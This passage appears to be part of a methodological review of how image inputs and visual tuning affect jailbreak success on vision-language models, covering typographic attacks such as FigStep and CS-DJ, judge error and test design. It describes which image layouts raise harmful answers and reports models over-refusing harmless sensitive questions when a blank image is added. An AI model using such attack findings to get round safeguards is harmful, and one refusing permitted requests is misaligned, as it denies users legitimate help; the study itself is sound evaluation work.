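The first two columns isolate the effect of adding the photograph, which is close to zero. GPT-4o answered four requests without the photograph and none with it. The paper flags GLM-4.1V as an exception because its rate rose with the photograph, but the rise is only about seven requests out of 313, which chance could easily produce with one try per request. The text-only rates are too low to fall much, but they could have shown a rise as large as LLaVA-1.5's.

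The rise in the attack columns is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.3% to 28.4% on CS-DJ, and the paper attributes the rise to the image. But the attacks also replace the written request with a harmless instruction. The New York team didn't run FigStep's typed-out control, so some of the rise in each attack column may come from the wording.

The study also tests no backbones, so it can't measure erosion. But its text-only scores imply that erosion on these plainly worded requests could be at most about 0.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 8.6 for GLM-4.1V.

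### FigStep on newer models

FigStep's success rates ranged from 0% on GPT-4o to 73% on GLM-4.1V. InternVL3.5-8B, which the researchers tested separately, scored 14%. In 2023, Gong and colleagues reported an average success rate of 82.5% across six open models.

The two studies used different requests and judges, and Gong and colleagues allowed five tries, though one was usually enough against LLaVA. Even so, an old FigStep score is a poor predictor of a newer model's score. GLM-4.1V's 73% also shows that newer models aren't necessarily safer.

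A model with a low FigStep score can still respond unsafely to other typographic images. GPT-4o never gave a harmful answer to FigStep but gave one to 81% of the MML requests. Since it could evidently read disguised text, it probably refused the FigStep requests rather than misreading them. Shrinking the FigStep text and placing it beside ordinary photographs raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers from 29% to 64%, while GPT-4o's stayed at zero.

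Li and colleagues found that harmful words in an image now trigger refusals more readily than harmful scenes do. They asked ten models the same neutral question about the activity in an image. The models refused between 62% and 100% of the time when the image showed harmful text, and between 10% and 93% of the time when it showed a harmful scene. Every model refused less often for scenes than for text. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89% of the time for text and 58% for scenes.

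Li and colleagues infer that reading the words activates refusals the model learned from text. This is plausible, but a scene is often less specific than a sentence, so some answers about scenes may have been harmless.

The same kinds of image made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse unrelated, harmless questions more often. It refused 2% of these questions without an image, 25% with an image of a harmful scene and 43% with an image of harmful text.

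*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* hints at the same reversal on MM-SafetyBench. Moving the whole instruction into the picture raised harmful answers by 5.0 points over the benchmark's generated pictures, the smallest gap with any of its four original versions. On the three models tested, generated pictures must therefore have drawn harmful answers more often than the other three versions did. On LLaVA-1.5, they did so far less often than typographic images.

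### When a difference can be credited to one property

Two pictures usually differ in several ways at once. To deal with this, the researchers behind *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* measured a set of properties before showing the images to the models:

- the number of tiles in the picture
- how varied its pixels are
- its file size after JPEG compression
- how closely it matches the request, according to the image encoder CLIP
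- whether its parts are photographs, generated scenes, plain colours or noise
- how much of the picture the harmful text occupies

They measured pixel variety as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i, and the team averaged H over the red, green and blue channels. A plain FigStep image scores about 0.9 bits, while a grid full of photographs scores about 6.4.

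Under the attribution rule, a difference in success rate is attributed to a property only if no other measured property changed. If two or more changed, the difference is labeled "jointly attributed" and isn't divided among them. For example, replacing the plain blocks around the FigStep text with photographs raised the success rate on Gemma, but it also changed the entropy, the file size and the source of the pictures, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of them.

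The team set this rule after collecting the data, which gave them some freedom in what to emphasise. The rule is still strict. Of the 13 main comparisons, five passed a correction for multiple testing, but only one could be attributed to a single property.

That comparison used the CS-DJ grid, in which three of the twelve tiles show parts of the request as text and the other nine are filler. In one condition, the filler was scenes generated to match the request. In the other, the researchers paired each request with scenes generated for a different one. The written instruction, text tiles and layout stayed the same. Because both conditions used the same collection of scenes, their average entropy and file size matched almost exactly.

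Removing the match between image and request lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's attack success rate from 23.2% to 11.3%, averaged over three tries per request. None of 10,000 random reshuffles of the answers produced a difference that large. This comparison is cleaner than MM-SafetyBench's relevance test, in which the relevant and irrelevant pictures came from different sources.

The reassigned scenes were still harmful, and 84% came from a different category of harm. A model might refuse more often when the image and the request involve two kinds of harm instead of one. Reassigning scenes only within a category still lowered the rate by 8.9 points, so mixing categories can't explain most of the effect.

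Two explanations remain. A matching scene may make the model more willing to answer, or a harmful scene on another subject may make it more likely to refuse. The evidence is mixed:

- Matching scenes scored 9.3 points higher than ordinary unrelated photographs, which favours the first explanation.
- Qwen's answers contained refusal phrases 64% of the time with reassigned scenes, compared with 44% for ordinary photographs, which favours the second.

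Neither comparison is decisive, because photographs differ from generated scenes in more than subject. Testing harmless generated scenes would help separate the explanations, but the team didn't run that control.

The result is also limited to one model. The drops of 6 points for Gemma, 3 for GLM-4.1V and 2 for GPT-4o were not statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only effects of about 6 to 10 points, so smaller ones may exist. On a second set of 119 requests, Qwen's rate also fell, from 34% to 28%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

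### White padding and other accidental differences

One of the study's larger differences came from the image layout. The original CS-DJ code places each filler photograph on a white background, while the team's version resizes the photographs to fill their tiles. Gemma gave harmful answers to 60% of requests with the white padding and 41% without it. White pixels made up 84% of the padded images and 33% of the resized ones.

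The attribution rule can't identify the cause of this gap, because white space and borders weren't measured. The two versions also used different methods to shrink the photographs. Because the rule checks only measured properties, it can attribute a gap to one of them when the real cause is an unmeasured property that changed at the same time.

In another experiment, blurring the filler photographs raised Gemma's rate from 41% to 55%, scrambling them raised it to 61%, and replacing them with plain colour raised it to 58%. Clear photographs seem to make Gemma less likely to answer, which may explain the effect of white padding, since it leaves less room for them. Whatever the cause, two laboratories could run what they both call CS-DJ on the same model and get scores 19 points apart.

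The color and size of a blank image can change how often a model refuses harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues asked models harmless questions on sensitive subjects and varied only the blank canvas. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one. Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 percentage points higher with a large white canvas than with a small one.

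A larger image takes up more tokens, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether the added length alone made Qwen refuse more often. They added irrelevant text that used as many tokens as the largest canvas. Qwen refused 54% of the questions with the extra text, the same as without it, but 86% with the canvas, so length can't explain the increase.

A drop in harmful answers isn't always an improvement in judgement. The blank canvas that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful answers also raised its refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions from 12% to 63%, while its refusals of ordinary instructions stayed at 2%. The canvas seems to have made Claude more cautious about anything that sounded sensitive, rather than better at recognising harm.

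The direction of the effect can depend on the wording, as with FigStep on LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues sent Qwen3-VL-8B four encoded forms of request as text, then added a white canvas to each. Harmful answers fell by up to 12 points for three of the forms and rose by 10 points for the fourth, though that rise was only borderline significant.

### Missing text and blocked requests

The researchers behind *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* also found a serious fault in two of their own earlier tests. They had wanted to know whether a busier picture makes an attack more successful, so they built CS-DJ pictures with one, four and twelve tiles. The results looked convincing:

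| Model | 1 tile | 4 tiles | 12 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 4.8% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.0% | 19.5% | 61.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 11.8% | 21.1% | 82.1% |

But the software added tiles in a fixed order, and the three with the harmful text came last, so only the twelve-tile picture contained the request. The smaller pictures had low scores at least partly because they didn't ask for anything harmful. A second test kept the picture's overall size constant but repeated this mistake, and Gemma's rate jumped again, from 6% with four tiles to 46% with twelve.

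In a corrected test, every picture had twelve tiles and included the harmful text. The researchers varied only the number of different images shown in the nine filler tiles, using one, three or nine. Gemma's rate barely moved (46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%), and Qwen's rise from 18.5% to 22.0% was within the range expected by chance. Variety in the filler therefore probably doesn't have a large effect on these two models. The test can't show whether the number of tiles matters, because that number never changed.

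The Claude Sonnet 4.5 results had a different problem, because the test software recorded errors and empty answers from Anthropic's service as refusals. According to the logs, this happened for all 313 CS-DJ pictures that used random noise as filler. Their success rate was zero, compared with 32% for pictures with ordinary photographs, but this difference is not evidence of a strong image effect. The service also blocked 42% of requests with matching scenes but only 4% of those with ordinary photographs.

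Claude's results therefore reflect both the model's responses and the provider's blocking. Leaving out the blocked requests doesn't fix the comparison, because the remaining requests differ between conditions. The team checked these CS-DJ variants for blocking but not the main FigStep and MML runs, so blocking could also partly explain Claude's scores of 1% and 2% on those runs.

Commercial hosting doesn't always distort a test. Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Gemma 3 12B through a commercial service and on their own machines, and its refusal rates differed by at most 3 percentage points. Testers can make this comparison only for models whose weights are public.

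### Matched versions written by people

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, took a less controlled approach with more varied requests. They tested four models in English and Mexican Spanish on 363 harmful scenarios written by people experienced in attacking AI models. Each model received every scenario in a text-only version and a version with an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

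| Model | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Across all models and both languages, text-only requests succeeded 26.0% of the time and requests with images 24.4%. Adding an image had no clear overall effect in the statistical model. The main exception was Pixtral Large, which gave harmful answers more often to text alone.

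These differences can't be attributed strictly to the image. The two versions of a scenario share an aim and a strategy, but Ford and colleagues don't say that the wording was identical. In 58% of the image versions, the text was harmful and the picture harmless, so the text alone still revealed the harm. Only a quarter placed text inside the image, and the rest paired a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption. An average over this mix could hide a large effect in the smaller groups.

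The results can be very different when the picture does carry the request. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that on some recent models a visually encoded request succeeded more often than its textual equivalent. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate was 40.9% for the visual version and 10.7% for the textual one.

Ford and colleagues also list English scores for the previous generation of models on the same scenarios. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 30.1% of text-only requests and 8.4% of requests with images. For GPT-5, the rates were 17.7% and 18.6%. If the raters were equally strict in both rounds, OpenAI's newer model was safer with text and less safe with images, although the average of the two rates hardly changed, from 19.2% to 18.1%.

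## How the choice of judge changes the answer

The experiments so far used several kinds of judge, which disagree most about answers that are neither a refusal nor real help. A model may misread the request, describe the picture, give advice with a warning attached, or agree to help and then offer nothing useful. Misreadings and descriptions are more likely when the request includes a picture. A judge that counts them as harmful can therefore make a model look less safe with pictures, even if it gives harmful answers no more often than it does with text alone.

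### What each judge counts as a success

The table shows how the published rules treat these in-between answers. "Success" means that the attack succeeded.

| Judge | Off-topic answer | Description of the picture | Help with a disclaimer | Vague but willing reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal word list | success | success | success, unless the disclaimer contains a listed phrase | success |
| GPT-4 with MM-SafetyBench's rules | failure | failure | failure in law, finance and health; elsewhere depends on content | success in law, finance and health; elsewhere depends on content |
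| Llama Guard | failure if the text is harmless | failure if the text is harmless | depends on content | usually failure |
| Human labels in four classes | neutral, or not applicable if incoherent | usually neutral | harmful if the help is harmful | harmful only if the content could do harm |
| StrongREJECT rubric | usually failure | usually failure | success if specific and convincing | part marks; success from half marks |

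A word list measures willingness to answer rather than harm. In an example from Pantazopoulos and colleagues, a model asked how to screen job candidates by race may respond with ways to prevent discrimination. Their human labellers would call this response neutral, but a word list would count it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

The StrongREJECT rubric, which *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* uses, gives credit by degree:

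score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The judge marks refusal as 1 or 0 and rates convincingness and specificity from 1 to 5. The researchers rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, so their pass mark of one half corresponds to an average rating of 3. A vague answer that gets 2 for specificity still counts as a success if it gets 4 for convincingness.

Judges also differ in the inputs they receive. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which received the prompt and the answer as text. It classifies an answer as safe if the answer fits none of 14 categories of harm. If the harmful part of a request is in the image, a text-only judge may not have enough information to identify what the answer is helping with.

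### How judging errors create or hide an image effect

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it marks as harmful. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. Together they determine the score that a benchmark reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests, with or without an image. The judge correctly flags 95% of harmful answers in both conditions. Its false-positive rate is 5% on text but 30% with images, because the model often describes the image and the judge counts that as compliance.

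| Condition | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers wrongly marked | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.95 × 20% = 19% | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 23% |
| With image | 0.95 × 20% = 19% | 0.30 × 80% = 24% | 43% |

The benchmark would report an image effect of 20 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

The opposite error, missing harmful answers, can hide a real effect. Suppose the true rate doubles from 20% on text to 40% with images, but a judge without access to the images detects only 45% of the harmful answers in the image condition. With false positives at 5% throughout, the observed rates are 23% and 21%, so the images seem to make the model slightly safer. Sensitivity can be even lower than this. Llama Guard's was 5% in Hu and colleagues' VLSBench sample.

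A judge that makes the same errors in both conditions is less of a problem. The formula then gives

observed difference = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true difference

If a judge flags 95% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 18. Error rates that stay constant across conditions can make an effect look smaller, but they can't create one. The same reasoning applies to erosion, where the error rates may not be constant because the backbone and the tuned model may give different kinds of harmless answer.

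Repeated tries raise the chance of a false positive as well as a real success. If the judge has a 5% false-positive rate and each prompt gets five tries, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still have a measured attack success rate of about 23%, or somewhat less if the judge repeats the same mistakes on similar answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that conclusions about relative safety often rest on comparing unlike things or on measurements with low validity, which don't capture what they are supposed to. A judge whose errors depend on the condition causes both problems. The percentages for the two conditions have the same name, but one includes far more harmless answers than the other.

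### Harmless answers about the wrong part of the picture

The 30% in the example is invented, but judges do make this kind of error. Yu, Bae and Moon studied answers that deal with a harmless part of a harmful scene in *Revisiting VLLM Safety Evaluation*. One VLSBench item pairs a picture meant to suggest computer hacking with a question about what is needed to achieve the person's look. The model recommends a hooded cloak and a mask, and the benchmark's judge marks the answer unsafe.

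They call such answers "not safety-grounded" and add steps to the judging to find them. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, first sets aside answers that describe things not in the picture. It then gives the new label to answers that don't deal with the dangerous part of the scene. It applies the benchmark's original safe-or-unsafe rule only to the remaining answers and to plain refusals, which skip the earlier steps.

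Yu and colleagues applied this to six models on 448 VLSBench items and all 167 SIUO items. The original rules had marked most of these harmless answers as unsafe, 83% to 94% on VLSBench and 60% to 85% on SIUO. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shares were 93% and 82%.

These errors can make up a large part of a model's score. On SIUO, more than 43% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers were not safety-grounded, not counting those that misdescribed the picture. The original rule marked 69% of these answers unsafe, so they contributed about 30 percentage points to the model's unsafe rate.

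Whether all of these are errors depends on what the benchmark is for. VLSBench requires a refusal or a suitable warning, so an answer that overlooks the danger fails even if it's harmless. But such an answer doesn't help separate the two causes, because it is evidence neither that the model's refusals are damaged nor that they work on text and fail on images. Yu and colleagues also report no human check of o4-mini's labels, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

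This error is much less likely in a text-only test, where the request names the harm and the model can't focus on a different part of a scene. A caption experiment in the same paper suggests how much this focus matters. Yu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 Vision 11B 500 harmful requests with a written caption in place of the picture. The model refused 79.6% when the caption mentioned the danger and 54.2% when the caption described only harmless details. With a word list as the judge, those results would become attack success rates of 20.4% and 45.8%, although Yu and colleagues think the extra answers were probably harmless.

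Off-topic answers also cause most of the disagreement among stronger judges. Azulay and colleagues had three language models sort each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. All three agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations. Of the 624 disagreements, 74% involved the misunderstanding label, most often against full compliance. Only 24 were between refusal and full compliance. Modern judges evidently recognise refusals, but they have more trouble telling whether other answers help with the harmful task.

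Azulay and colleagues counted only full compliance as a success and broke ties in favour of the safer label. This reduces false positives but misses some harmful answers.

### The same answers under a second judge

The two judges Zong and colleagues used often disagree about the amount of erosion. The table shows the erosion in percentage points for each pair of models.

| Backbone → tuned model | Test | Rise by word list | Rise by Llama Guard |
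|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | AdvBench, plain | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| | AdvBench, forced opening | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| | XSTest, unsafe | 17.0 | 9.5 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | AdvBench, plain | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| | AdvBench, forced opening | 24.4 | 16.8 |
| | XSTest, unsafe | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-chat → MiniGPT-v2 | AdvBench, plain | 19.0 | 10.4 |
| | AdvBench, forced opening | 15.0 | 11.4 |
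| | XSTest, unsafe | 13.5 | 4.5 |

Llama Guard gives a smaller rise than the word list in eight of the nine comparisons. MiniGPT-v2's erosion is clear under both judges. For the larger LLaVA, erosion on requests without a forced opening is 1.7 to 4.5 points with the word list and close to zero with Llama Guard.

Neither judge is clearly right. The word list counts harmless answers as harmful when the model doesn't refuse, while Llama Guard misses some harmful ones. In an example from Zong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote a fake product review on request, and Llama Guard classified it as safe, presumably because the review reads like any other and the harm lies in the plan to deceive customers. Because of such misses, Zong and colleagues used the word list as their main judge.

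Llama Guard can also be stricter than the word list. With the forced opening, it marked 81.0% of Vicuna-7B's answers as harmful, while the word list marked 69.4%. At least some of those answers must have contained both a refusal phrase and material that Llama Guard classified as unsafe.

It can even be unclear which judge a study used. To measure how often models refuse harmless questions, Lee and colleagues describe a keyword method in their main text but a GPT-4 check in their appendix. This might help explain why Llama-2-Chat refused so many more harmless questions in their tests than in those of Zong and colleagues.

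*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* compares the StrongREJECT rubric, run on GPT-4o mini, with a smaller judge trained for the same task. For Gemma 3 4B's answers to FigStep images, the two judges' attack success rates differed by 0.02 when the picture showed only the text, 0.08 with plain blocks around the text, 0.18 with unrelated photographs and 0.10 with matching scenes. The 0.18 may overstate the disagreement, because the original run with the smaller judge used noise instead of the photographs. The 0.10 gap for matching scenes is still nearly as large as the only effect the study attributes to a single image property (0.12).

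The researchers also re-scored GPT-4o's answers, since a judge from the same family as the model might favour it. On the FigStep images, the rubric gave zero in all four conditions and the smaller judge gave between 5% and 10%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were refusals under the rubric, so the smaller judge's positives may be mostly false.

### Agreement with people

Human checks of these judges are rare and small. Liu and colleagues, who built MM-SafetyBench, had three engineers compare GPT-4's judgements with their own. Liu and colleagues report that the quality was similar but give no agreement figure. Zong and colleagues checked GPT-4 on 100 answers, half of which it had judged unsafe. One of the researchers labelled the answers without seeing GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with it on 81. GPT-4 had missed 11 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 8 harmless ones.

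The largest check is in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, where one person labelled 250 of the FigStep answers. The person and the rubric judge agreed on 0.800 of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.594. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.51, so the judge achieved roughly 59% of the possible improvement over chance.

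A single agreement figure can't show whether the errors differ between conditions. The published rates for each condition are detailed enough to work out both kinds of error:

| Image | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep text alone | 80% (33 of 41) | 11% (3 of 28) |
| Text with plain blocks | 78% (25 of 32) | 19% (6 of 32) |
| Text with unrelated photographs | 85% (29 of 34) | 28% (7 of 25) |
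| Text with matching scenes | 78% (28 of 36) | 27% (6 of 22) |

Sensitivity is similar across conditions, but false positives are more common when the picture contains photographs or scenes. If these rates applied to all answers, a true rate of 20% would be measured as 25% with text alone and 39% with unrelated photographs.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose many borderline answers, on which any judge makes more mistakes. The difference between 3 of 28 and 7 of 25 could also easily be chance. The researchers conclude that judging errors don't change their findings, because the main ordering of conditions stays the same under human labels. This is better evidence for the ordering than for the sizes of the effects. All four conditions also include an image, so the check gives no error rate for answers to text-only prompts and can't validate a comparison between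 text-only and image prompts.

### Why MM-SafetyBench scores of 72% and 96% aren't comparable

Liu and colleagues report an average of 72.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench with combined images, and Lee and colleagues report 96.4% for their tuned Llama 2. This gap doesn't establish that the second model is much less safe, because the scores come from different judges. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 with rules for each scenario, while Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 with its own categories.

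Differences between the models probably explain little of the gap. Lee and colleagues also list the public LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Liu and colleagues tested, at 97.3% across three image benchmarks. Wang, Guan and colleagues scored it at 96.4% on MM-SafetyBench itself.

The disclaimer rule for law, finance and health can't explain the gap either. With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaVA-1.5-7B already scored 98.6% in the five political and professional scenarios, so a higher average would have to come almost entirely from the eight plainly harmful ones, where it scored 55.6%. Even if Llama Guard had marked every answer in the first five as harmful, an overall 96.4% would require about 94% in the other eight.

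Llama Guard may have flagged answers that GPT-4 rated harmless or off-topic. The text given to each judge may also matter. A judge shown the original question instead of the reworded one could flag an innocuous answer because of harmful words in the question. Differences in the images, prompts or decoding settings could contribute too. Running both judges on the same saved answers would show how much of the 24-point gap comes from judging.

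### What a sound check of the judge needs

The same judge has to score the backbone, the tuned model without an image and the tuned model with one, using the same instructions and the same description of the harmful aim. One table in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* mixes scores from different judges. It lists the jailbreak success rate on Gemma as 64% with unrelated photographs and 50% with matching scenes, but the first rate came from the rubric and the second from the smaller judge. In a separate run where both scores came from the rubric, the rates were 64% and 60%. The researchers draw no conclusion from the mixed comparison.

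People also need to label a sample of answers from every condition, without knowing the judge's verdict. The sample should include answers that the judge called safe as well as ones it called harmful. If q is the share of all answers in a condition that the judge marked harmful, then

estimated true rate = q × (share of "harmful" verdicts that people confirm) + (1 − q) × (share of "safe" verdicts that people call harmful)

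In Zong and colleagues' check, people confirmed 84% of GPT-4's "unsafe" verdicts and disagreed with 22% of its "safe" ones. If those shares held in a condition where GPT-4 marked only 10% of answers unsafe, the estimated true rate would be 28%. The shares may well differ there, because a condition with many plain refusals is easier to judge, so each condition needs its own sample of human-checked verdicts.

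The samples can't be very small. With 100 harmless answers from each of two conditions and a false-positive rate around 10%, the estimated difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 8 points. That is precise enough to rule out the invented 20-point effect but not a 5-point one. Human labelers also make errors, so at least two people should label some of the same answers.

The judge should record a model's failures to understand separately from its refusals. Azulay and colleagues' four labels do this, and Yu and colleagues' extra label also covers answers in which the model reads the picture correctly but overlooks the danger. Empty and blocked responses also need their own label because they reveal little about the model.

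All of these answers should stay in the total. Suppose a model gives 20 harmful answers to 100 requests with images and 20 to 100 requests without, but misunderstands 30 of the requests with images and none of the others. Dropping the misunderstood requests would raise the image score from 20% to 29% and leave the text score at 20%. The difference would again look like an effect of the images.

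## A test design that separates the two causes

An accurate judge makes each score more reliable, but separating the two causes also depends on which scores a study collects. Researchers now often cite both causes as known. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), for example, cites work showing that visual tuning weakens the safety a model inherits, and other work showing that images produce internal states in which the safety mechanism doesn't activate. This evidence comes from separate experiments on different models and requests, so it can't show how much each cause contributes to any one model's failure rate.

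### What earlier studies could identify

The table lists the main experiments and their controls. "Same wording" means the written request stayed the same when the researchers added or changed the image.

| Study | Backbone baseline | Text-only split | Same wording | Harmless-image control | Judge | What it could identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | no | yes | no | in a side test | GPT-4, compared with three engineers | an upper limit on erosion |
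| FigStep | only through frozen MiniGPT-4 | yes | on 50 questions | no | people | image effect, on those 50 questions |
| Zong and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | word list and Llama Guard | erosion |
| Pantazopoulos and colleagues | yes | no | yes | blank image | people | total rise only |
| HADES, before the attack | yes | yes | yes | blank image | classifier, checked on attack answers only | both causes |
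| Lee and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no | Llama Guard 3 | erosion |
| Liu, Shang and colleagues | no | yes | yes | blank and noisy images | Llama 3.1 8B | image effect |
| Qi and colleagues | no, but frozen | no | between images | ordinary image | people | effect of the optimised pixels |
| JailBreakV | yes, but used to select the requests | no | between images | blank, noise and photo | Llama Guard | differences between images |
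| Liu and colleagues, CSR-Bench | no | yes | no | no | GPT-5 nano, with a human check | image and rewording combined |
| *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* | no | yes | yes, except in the published attacks | unrelated photo | GPT-4o mini, checked on 250 answers | effect of a harmless photo and of matching scenes |
| Zhang and colleagues | no | yes | yes | blank image | language model, with small human checks | effect of attaching an image |
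| Li and colleagues, safety neurons | no | yes | yes | blank, noise and photo | GPT-4o | image effect |

Only the HADES test had all three cells with the same wording, and even there MiniGPT-4's text-only score didn't match its frozen backbone's.

The last three studies in the table have some of the most careful image controls but no backbone baseline. Adding one would take little work for open models with a public backbone.

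### Nine scores and their differences

A fuller design uses the scores below, with the same judge and decoding settings throughout. B and T mean the same as before, but V and W now have versions for different images.

| Score | Model and input | Subtract | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | untouched backbone, plain request | – | – |
| X | backbone tuned equally long on text alone, plain request | B | the effect of further text training |
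| T | vision-language model, plain request | X | what visual tuning adds to that |
| V₀ | the same model and request, blank image | T | the presence of an image |
| V₁ | the same, unrelated photo | V₀ | ordinary picture content |
| V₂ | the same, attack image | V₁ | whatever sets the attack image apart |
| W | vision-language model, attack's wording with the image's words typed out | T | the change of wording |
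| W₀ | the same, blank image | W | the presence of an image with that wording |
| W₂ | the attack itself, with the words in the picture | W₀ | moving the words into the picture |

For harmful photographs and adversarial images, the written request doesn't change, and the total rise splits into five parts:

V₂ − B = (X − B) + (T − X) + (V₀ − T) + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁)

With an adversarial image, the photo in V₁ should be the picture from which the optimisation started.

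The W rows are for attacks such as FigStep, which change the written request and put the harmful words in the picture. Gong and colleagues' control compared W₂ with W, so the image effect they measured combines the presence of an image with the move of the harmful words from text to picture. Adding W₀ separates these two effects. Both text-only backbones should also get the attack's wording, because visual tuning may weaken refusals of indirect requests more than refusals of direct ones.

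A pictured scene has no words to type out, so the tester needs a sentence that conveys the same request, like those Gemini wrote for CSR-Bench. People who haven't seen any results should check that the sentence is no more explicit than the picture.

A test should include several harmless images, not just one blank image and one photo, and assign them to requests at random, because refusal rates can depend on which harmless image is used. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite harmless questions on sensitive subjects, it refused 34% of them when the image was a blank canvas and 63% when it was an unrelated line drawing.

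The text around the request also has to match across conditions. In another of their experiments, mentioning an attached file in the system message raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals of such questions from 24% to 40%, even though nothing was attached. If only the image prompts mention an attachment, some of V₀ − T may come from that wording.

Every condition also needs harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous. On CSR-Bench, adding images lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of safe answers to harmful requests by 8.3 points, and its rate of normal answers to harmless ones by 13.5. A general shift towards complying would have raised the second rate. The model was probably worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, or at understanding the pictures. (The published figures also imply a text score of 103.7% for LLaVA-1.5 on the harmless requests, so at least one of them is wrong.)

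### Visual tuning or any further training?

LLaVA's visual tuning included images, but it also trained the model on several hundred thousand helpful answers. Those answers might have weakened the model's refusals even without the images, and X tests this possibility.

LLaVA's original second-stage data would suit this control well, because GPT-4 wrote the examples from captions and object positions. A tester could replace each image with that text, keep the instruction and answer, and train the backbone with the same number of updates and the same learning rate. Matching the answers matters most, because training makes them more probable. The inputs would still differ in length because an image usually uses more tokens than its caption.

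If X were close to T, images would contribute little to the erosion. If X were close to B, the erosion would depend on something specific to visual tuning.

Choi and colleagues' similar control showed no loss of instruction-following, but refusals may be more fragile.

Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models. Testers therefore need several training runs for both the text-tuned and the visually tuned model, or they may mistake a difference between runs for an effect of the images. This is realistic for a model the size of LLaVA, but probably only the developers could do it at the scale of Qwen3-VL.

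### Scores near 0% and 100%

Percentage points can make two equally strong causes look very different. Suppose visual tuning multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by four, and adding an image multiplies them by four again:

| Backbone | Tuned model, text only | Tuned model, with image | Erosion | Image effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4% | 45.7% | 12.4 points | 28.3 points |
| 50% | 80.0% | 94.1% | 30.0 points | 14.1 points |

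On requests that the backbone nearly always refuses, the image seems more than twice as important as erosion. On harder requests, the reverse is true. Log-odds avoid this problem:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Measured this way, erosion is log-odds(T) − log-odds(B), and the image effect is log-odds(V) − log-odds(T). The two still add up to the total rise, and in both rows of the table they're equal. But log-odds are undefined at 0% or 100% and very imprecise near those values, so testers should report the counts and percentages too.

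A very low rate of harmful answers can also hide an effect completely. Zhang and colleagues tested three generations of one family of open models with and without a blank canvas. Harmful answers were already rare in all three and hardly changed. With the canvas, refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions rose by 8 points in the oldest model, 1 in the middle one and 28 in the newest, and only the last rise was statistically significant. A test with only harmful requests would have missed the newest model's sensitivity to the canvas.

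The canvas could change the newest model's answers more when the harmful requests were encoded, but the direction of the change depended on the encoding. Its effect on encoded requests may therefore differ from its effect on plain ones.

The test should probably include plain requests of varied difficulty, with many that the backbone answers between 20% and 80% of the time. Testers should choose these requests using models outside the comparison, to avoid the selection problem in JailBreakV's backbone scores.

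### Comparing answers to the same requests

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 200 requests sent as text alone and to 52 when a blank image is added. If the two scores came from different sets of requests, the 6-point difference would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

If both conditions use the same requests, a tester can count how many answers changed in each direction. For example, 14 might become harmful and 2 might stop being harmful. If the image had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. If instead 42 became harmful and 30 stopped being harmful, the two scores would still be 40 and 52, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

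This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Zhang and colleagues used for their comparisons. It also gives a rough idea of how many requests a study needs:

n ≈ 7.8 · d / δ²

If 15% of requests change result in either direction and the net change is 5 percentage points, the study needs about 470 requests to have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 100 requests, it could reliably detect only a net change of about 11 points.

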